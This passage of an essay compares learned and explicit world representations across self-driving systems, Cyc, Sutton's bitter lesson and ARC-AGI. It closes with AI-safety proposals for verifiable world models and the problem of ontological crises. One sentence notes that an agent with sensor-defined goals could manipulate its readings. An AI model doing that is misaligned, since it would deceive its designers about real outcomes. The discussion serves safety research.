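Tesla is the best-known advocate of this approach. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained why in a post that qwagrox's *Introduction* partly reproduces. He argues that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult", so it is easier to learn them from data, and that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". In an end-to-end system, the training signal passes from the controls back to the sensor inputs, as Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* also reports. Perception can therefore learn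 whatever helps the car drive. Elluswamy accepts that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that joint training can make failures harder to trace, and that a network may rely too much on the car's own motion or its route and too little on the images. For example, it could learn that a car already braking usually keeps braking, which would match many recordings without requiring the network to detect a red light.

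### Training every stage for planning

UniAD, built by Hu and colleagues, keeps the stages but trains them together. It tracks objects, maps lanes, forecasts motion and predicts which parts of the road will be occupied, then plans a path. The stages pass each other queries, which are lists of learned numbers. One query might represent a particular car. The network can decode it into a box, and training penalises errors in that box, but the next stage receives the query itself. The planner can also use a learned overhead view of the scene.

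The queries can carry information that a box would lose. Hu and colleagues report a case in which UniAD planned a reasonable path even though its tracking output missed objects or gave them the wrong heading. The drawback is that the visible list of objects does not fully explain the path.

To test whether the intermediate tasks help, the researchers trained versions with different ones removed. Path error is the average distance from the path a human driver took.

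| Version | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks except occupancy | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All tasks | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All tasks, as separate outputs of a shared network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The full system had 44% fewer collisions than the planning-only version. The last row suggests that the planner has to be able to use the boxes and lanes, since the version that only produced them alongside the path did worse than the version with no intermediate tasks.

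Most of the reduction in collisions came from adding occupancy prediction. After UniAD's network proposes a path, a hand-written optimisation step moves the path away from areas the network predicts will be occupied. In another experiment, adding this step lowered the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, though it also moved the path slightly further from the human driver's. So part of the benefit comes from correcting the plan against an explicit prediction, rather than from better learned features.

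These tests used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, so the car never drives the path the network plans and other traffic cannot react to it. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) questions this kind of evaluation. On a related version of the test, a small network given the car's own motion but no images had an average path error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 for UniAD. A low path error is therefore weak evidence that a network understands the road.

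Later results also make the intermediate tasks look less essential. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a planner that needs no hand-labelled 3D boxes. Its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. The evidence for training perception and planning together is more consistent. In *UniTeD* (2026), moving from separate to unified perception and planning raised a standard planning score by 2.8 points.

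An unnamed bottleneck can also be too narrow. UniAD's planner compresses the whole scene into a single query. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested UniAD in a simulation where the car follows its own plan, and UniAD got a driving score of 45.12. Training it to judge possible speeds by several criteria lowered the score to 40.50. Keeping this training objective but giving each criterion its own query raised the score to 59.44. Judging the different criteria apparently required different information about the scene, which one query could not supply.

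### Objects and paths written as text

EMMA, a research model from Waymo, describes the road in words (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It is a small version of Google's Gemini, adapted to take camera images and write everything else as text, including boxes around objects, lanes and the planned path. A pedestrian might appear as "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]", where the numbers are coordinates in metres.

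Before generating a path, EMMA can generate a description of the scene, a list of the objects that matter, a description of what those objects are doing, and a decision such as "Keep speed, then brake." The object list improved planning by 1.5% and the decision improved it by 3.0%. Combining these two with the descriptions of what the objects were doing improved it by 6.7%. The scene description made no difference. It is unsurprising that the decision helped most, because its labels come from the car's recorded future speed and so are a rough version of the answer.

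Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the descriptions rather than from reasoning through them to reach the path. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when EMMA wrote the path before the description. A language model writes in order, so a path written first cannot depend on a description written after it.

Training EMMA on separate perception tasks did not clearly improve its driving either. Adding object detection and lane estimation changed planning quality by 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8%. Detection improved by 5.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1%, so there is clearer evidence that learning to drive helped the model detect objects than that learning to detect objects helped it drive.

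In one example, EMMA slowed for a squirrel, although it had not been trained to detect squirrels. A planner limited to a list of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists would have had no entry for the animal. But a reader could not have told from EMMA's list of objects why the car slowed. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the listed objects and the planned path are not guaranteed to agree, though they usually do.

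### Waymo's two channels

Waymo's production system combines a structured description with learned numbers. Waymo describes three main components:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers). It outputs objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers.
- A vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets rare situations, such as the burning vehicle. It is too slow to control the car in real time, so it supplies hints.
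- A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, produce a map and generate the car's path.

The embeddings are a residual channel that can carry information no named variable describes, such as an officer's gesture, to the decoder. The training signal can also pass back through them from the path to the sensors. Even the representation of individual objects may be partly learned. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Waymo uses something like its 2024 research system MoST, which divides the scene into objects but describes each one with learned numbers instead of attributes chosen by a programmer.

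Waymo keeps the explicit objects and road layout for three purposes. The first is to check proposed paths. A separate onboard system compares each one with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block any that break them. At the junction described at the start, such a check could reject a path that crosses the stop line while the light is red.

The second is simulation. Engineers can take a recorded scene, change the weather or the behaviour of another car, and have a generative model produce matching camera and lidar data. Unlike recorded traffic, the simulated traffic reacts to the self-driving car. Simulating a compact list of objects also takes much less computation than simulating video. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that starts from a real event and continues with generated images of the car evading a vehicle going the wrong way.

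The third is training and evaluation. Given the positions of all the cars, a program can calculate whether a simulated path causes a collision and penalise the network for it. Calculating this from unnamed embeddings would be much harder.

The onboard check depends on an accurate description of the scene. It may approve a path through an object that perception missed, and it would also fail if the network had swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", as networks trained on the BDD-OIA driving images can. Waymo calls the checking system independent, but in its earlier account, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, so the checker and the path generator may share some errors. The checking system also uses AI, so it is not simply a list of readable rules.

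Neither of Waymo's accounts gives figures for how much the decoder relies on the named objects versus the embeddings. The published results for Steerling-8B also lack this kind of breakdown.

### Why crash rates cannot settle the question

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The company adjusts for where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes, but acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible.

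An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, also found a large advantage. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate of crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other driverless fleets because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

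Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* claims seven times fewer collisions with the system engaged, but a driver must supervise the system at all times, so the figure reflects the network and the human together. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, safety researcher Koopman concludes that none of the main claims in Tesla's November 2025 safety report withstand scrutiny. For example, Koopman notes that the US average used for comparison represents cars more than 12 years old.

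Even perfect crash statistics would not isolate the effect of an explicit state. Waymo uses lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. The companies also operate in different areas and under different kinds of supervision. Waymo's own design has changed from many specialised models to a few large ones, so its total mileage probably covers several designs.

A direct test would keep the car, sensors, maps and streets the same and remove only the explicit description of the road and the checks that depend on it. The closest evidence is a statement by Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said the company had tried purely end-to-end designs and found they fell short of its safety standard for a fleet as large as its own. Neither the interview nor the accompanying blog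 post gives figures for the comparison, and the conclusion favours Waymo over rivals whose businesses depend on end-to-end driving.

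## Who chooses the ontology, and what if it is wrong?

Waymo's system describes the road in terms that people can read, while Tesla prefers to let training determine what its network represents. AI researchers have argued about the same choice for decades, and learning has mostly worked better than hand-written knowledge. The best remaining reasons for an explicit ontology concern safety more than performance, but they also raise the question of what happens to a goal when the terms it was written in turn out to be wrong.

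### Forty years of hand-written common sense

Cyc is the largest attempt to write down an ontology of everyday life. Doug Lenat started it in 1984. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate that it contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions and took 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

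The staff found such facts by looking for what ordinary texts leave out. Someone who reads that a horse entered a barn while "its head" was still wet knows the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would write this down and then generalise it as far as it stayed true by default, for example to "animals have heads". A good generalisation saved a lot of work. Separate rules such as "no moose is a mouse" for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would number around 100 million. The staff instead gave Cyc the Linnaean classification and the single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

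A reasoning program chains these assertions together. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

1. A daughter is someone's child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person has just seen it.
3. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and they smile when they are happy.

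The answer is therefore "probably yes". Each rule has exceptions, so the chain is a strong argument rather than a proof, but a user can inspect every step and trace each rule to its source.

Cyc's notation can express nearly anything that English can, including what one person hopes that another believes, but this makes general-purpose reasoning extremely slow. The team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations, and had more than 1,100 of them by 2023. Lenat notes in a footnote that the team had quietly turned off the general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after it timed out on over a million queries in a row. Cyc's inference had also come to depend on people writing a method for each kind of problem.

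Lenat predicted that hand-coding would be only the first stage, and that Cyc would eventually learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments, according to a summary of Yuxi Liu's history of the project quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's builders considered it ready for use. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that Cyc ever reached general intelligence. Its known commercial uses were mostly searching and combining databases and specialised expert systems.

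Reading was a large part of Cyc's difficulty. Cyc could turn its own assertions into stilted English, but it had no reliable way to turn free English into assertions. It had a huge vocabulary and an inference layer, but not a good φ. Cyc is therefore strong evidence against writing everything by hand, but weaker evidence against choosing a vocabulary and training a network to map inputs onto it, as Koh and colleagues did with knee x-rays.

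Outsiders also cannot diagnose Cyc's failure well. Liu blames it partly on secrecy and insularity, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that other researchers may have ignored Cyc because it was a closed system.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a general conclusion from cases like this, though Cyc is not among his examples. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. His argument has four steps:

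1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's argument relies on the price of computation falling exponentially, so that far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Built-in knowledge doesn't grow this way, and it tends to complicate methods so that they make poorer use of the extra computation. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge and exploiting computation need not conflict in principle, but time spent on one leaves less for the other.

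His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that designers should build in only methods that can discover things like "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", rather than simple ways of thinking about them.

The chess and Go examples support this conclusion less directly than they seem to. A program can search millions of future positions only if it has an exact description of the board and the legal moves, and people wrote those descriptions. The winning chess program discarded much of the human advice about how to play well, but it kept an explicit world model. Computer vision supports the conclusion more directly, because learned features replaced edges and generalised cylinders, a hand-picked vocabulary for describing images. But Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions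 about space. So his lesson allows some very general structure but gives no rule for deciding how much.

The newer evidence is similarly mixed. The cancer networks did as well with random wiring as with real biological pathways, which fits Sutton's argument. The orbit experiments fit it only partly, because the network that predicted better had a worse representation of force.

Sutton's argument is about performance. Someone who wants a readable state so that an engineer can correct it may accept somewhat lower accuracy. The argument still matters to that person, because few developers will accept a loss of accuracy that grows with scale.

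### Chosen or discovered?

A sharper version of the argument holds that hand-coded ontologies failed because people picked them. On this view, every domain has natural divisions, where a few quantities carry nearly all the information about one part that matters to another. For example, a driver needs to know the position and speed of the car ahead, but not the state of each part in its engine. Designers cannot decide where these divisions lie, and if they draw them in the wrong place, they have to force the problem to fit. Training does find good divisions, but it stores them in a form that people cannot read, so the right project would be to make them readable.

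This view also implies that trial and error will be a slow way to find a good vocabulary. If the chosen concepts are wrong, the network is inaccurate or its internal activity is tangled, but neither problem shows what to change.

Supporters of sparse methods can reasonably reply that a partly correct guess can still help. Sparse autoencoders rely on the crude assumption that only a few concepts are active at once, yet the patterns they find are easier to interpret than single neurons. Some systems also get more informative feedback. For example, when OPINE-World detects that pushing boxes has mixed results, it can identify which type of object probably needs a new distinction.

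The deeper difficulty is that a domain may not have a single set of natural divisions. In one game, two players alternately claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2, 9, 4; 7, 5, 3; and 6, 1, 8, the winning sets are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals, so the game is the same as noughts and crosses. Every record of play can be described equally well in terms of sums or lines.

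When the rules change, one description may be easier to edit than the other. If diagonals stop counting, the description in lines needs one small edit, while the description in sums needs two odd exceptions, 2 + 5 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6. If the target becomes 16, the description in sums is easier to edit. Which division is more natural therefore depends on which changes are likely, and records of old games contain no information about that. In real domains, varied environments and experiments can provide this information, but designers may also know about some variations that are missing from the data.

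### What the ARC scores show

The ARC-AGI puzzles test this dispute well because no designer can write the rules in advance. In the first two versions, each puzzle has its own hidden rule. The solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied, and has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are games without instructions.

General models have improved on these tests very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November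 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup.

AlexNot, the purely symbolic entry, uses no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes it as an evolutionary search for the programs that best compress the examples, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts. People can read all of its reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per task.

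The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that general networks can work out unfamiliar games without a designer's list of objects, as Sutton would have predicted. It does not show how the networks represent the games internally, or whether they wrote explicit notes or programs along the way, as Rodionov's agents did. The 30-point gap between the two setups shows that the score also depends on the software around the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that the previous year's models were limited in their reasoning by the knowledge covered in their training, and that this produced new forms of contamination. Familiarity with similar games may also explain some of the later rise, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

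AlexNot's score shows that symbolic search can solve some of these puzzles very cheaply. Brute force probably doesn't explain the score, because ARC Prize removed the tasks known to be vulnerable to it. Case and Danger compare the result with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize lists as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. But those scores came from private tasks, while AlexNot's 13.33% came from public tasks that anyone can study, so it may overstate AlexNot's ability.

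The gap between 13.33% and 95.8% is too large for such details to matter. It is also striking because the test suits a hand-picked vocabulary, since the puzzles use only concepts that nearly everyone shares, such as movement, counting and sameness. AlexNot's designers therefore knew roughly what to include, whereas designers of a system for road junctions would have no such assurance. But the low score could be due to a weak search or the 30-second budget as much as to missing concepts, and it doesn't show what symbolic methods could do with as much computation as a large model uses.

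Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC won with 24.03%, so adding AlexNot probably helped, though the two scores may come from different tasks.

### Marcus's case for combining the two

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for such hybrids. He and Lenat accept that language models have uncanny abilities, but object that training makes their answers plausible, not necessarily correct. They suggest using each kind of system to check the other, by doubting a language model's claim if no logical argument supports it and a logical system's conclusion if hardly any human text contains an instance of it.

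In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus argues that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though he does not propose Cyc as a replacement for language models. He later argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that language models that improve by running code are already neurosymbolic systems.

Some of the evidence in the 2023 paper is now dated, such as the example in which ChatGPT could say that Romeo commits suicide but not whether he dies during the play. The request for a traceable argument remains relevant, because a language model's correct answer still does not show which facts produced it.

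Marcus is right that code is symbolic and that the strongest agents use a lot of it. This supports Cyc's use of symbols, but not its reliance on people to choose the vocabulary. When a language model writes a program for a new game, its training and the game determine the vocabulary. Sutton could accept all of these systems and still argue against building in human knowledge. The remaining dispute is whether people should set any of the terms, and the strongest reasons for doing so come from AI safety.

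### A world model to prove things about

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories:

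P(answer) = Σ P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose the car at the junction has to estimate the chance of a collision if it drives on. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, car B is slowing down for its red light, and the chance of a collision is 0.001. Under the other, which has a probability of 0.1, B's driver has not seen the light, and the chance is 0.3. Weighting each chance by the probability of its theory gives 0.0009 + 0.03, or about 3%. A system that kept only the more likely theory would have estimated 0.1%.

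Separating the world model from the inference machine makes sense because they can differ greatly in size. The rules of Go fit on a page, but choosing good moves takes a large network. The inference machine can also train on questions generated from the world model, without more real data. The main appeal for safety is that people could examine the theories separately from the conclusions, and that another AI's proposed action could be blocked whenever the estimated chance of harm was too high.

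*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the proof might show that the chance of hitting a pedestrian on a given trip is below one in a million. This plan needs an explicit ontology because the specification has to refer to things such as pedestrians.

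In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived limits on the chance of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. Their safeguard looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, so at the junction it would use 30% instead of the 3% average. The result requires the true theory to be among the candidates, so it offers no protection if every candidate leaves out cyclists. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, based on proofs of this kind.

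The main objection is that a proof holds only as far as its world model does. Andrew Dickson presses this point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical systems of most concern are too complex to model accurately enough. A line of arithmetic shows how much it matters. If the model puts the chance of harm at no more than ε, and its probabilities are within δ of the true ones, then

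true chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guaranteed bound is still about 1%. A proof a thousand times tighter would barely change it. Better theorem provers reduce ε, but δ depends on how well the model matches the world, which only observation can establish.

In Aguilar Martín's board game, even a perfect verifier could have certified losing plans, because the program it relied on lacked the tie-break rule.

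Designers can make δ matter less by using a cautious model, which allows for more possibilities than are likely. For example, a car's model could allow for a cyclist emerging from behind any parked van. The car's proof would then cover the hidden cyclist, but the car might hardly be able to move. A cautious model also doesn't help when concepts have lost their meaning, whether through a reasoning shortcut or, in a very rich world model, a simulated computer.

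### A corridor with an extra cell

When a world model is replaced with a better one, the new model may not contain the terms used in the specification. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its designers replace classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them. The agent then predicts more accurately but can no longer tell which outcomes it should prefer.

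His worked example is a corridor. An agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the fourth, at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. To keep the goal, it needs a translation from new states to old ones, which gives each new state s the value

new value of s = Σ P(old state r given s) × old value of r

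De Blanc chooses the translation by comparing how the two models behave. Translating a new state into the old model, taking a step there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the step in the new model. The sensor readings should also agree, and both conditions should hold in the other direction. A program searched for the translation that came closest to meeting these conditions. The table shows the best result from ten runs and the values it gives to his goal and to the different goal of standing in old cell 2.

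| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged, because the right-hand end looks and behaves the same in both models. The other goal is harder to interpret. In the four-cell corridor, cell 2 was both one step from the left end and the left half of the middle, so nobody had to say which one they meant. In the longer corridor these are different places, and measuring the corridor cannot show which one the designer wanted.

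De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is impractical for large ontologies, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He also considers defining goals only in terms of sensor readings, which do not change when the ontology does. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent could satisfy the goal by manipulating the readings.

Self-driving cars could have the same problem. Suppose a car has one rule for pedestrians and another for cyclists, and a better model replaces both classes with people, objects and the ways they move together. When the new model's description of someone pushing a bicycle is translated back into the old classes, the result might be half pedestrian and half cyclist. Averaging the two rules could then produce behaviour that neither rule's author would accept.

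### Fixing, bypassing or revising the vocabulary

Designers who want an explicit ontology can respond to its likely errors by keeping the vocabulary fixed, adding a side channel or allowing revisions.

A fixed vocabulary is the easiest to check, and goals written in it keep their wording. It suits a task like grading knees, where the profession has agreed on the terms and a doctor can handle cases they don't cover. In an open environment, such as OntoAct's factories, anything the vocabulary omits stays missing until someone notices.

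A side channel, like the remainder in Steerling-8B or the embeddings in Waymo's cars, can carry information that the named concepts omit, but a proof about those concepts then no longer covers the whole computation. A separate check on the output restores some of the protection, though only against dangers that the named concepts describe. Designers can also use the channel to look for missing concepts, because if the system relies on it heavily in certain situations, the list probably lacks a concept needed there.

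Letting the vocabulary change addresses omissions directly, as when OPINE-World adds "has a wall behind it" to its description of boxes. But Constantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, points out that changing an ontology generally changes one's values too. A person who does not know that other planets exist cannot prioritize exploring them. Constantin suggests judging a new ontology partly by using the current one to predict the results of adopting it, then evaluating those results by current values. This test would catch some harmful revisions but miss any harm that only the new ontology can describe.

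A revision that only divides old categories is much safer than other revisions, because each new state belongs to exactly one old state. Boxes with a wall behind them and boxes without one are all still boxes, so every existing rule and goal about boxes has a single exact translation. The five-cell corridor fails this test at cell 3, and the move from classical to quantum physics fails it almost everywhere. A system could divide categories by itself and stop for human approval whenever a new state has no single counterpart in the old vocabulary. Its designers would still have to review the divided categories from time to time, because a rule may have treated all boxes alike only because the old vocabulary had no terms for the difference.
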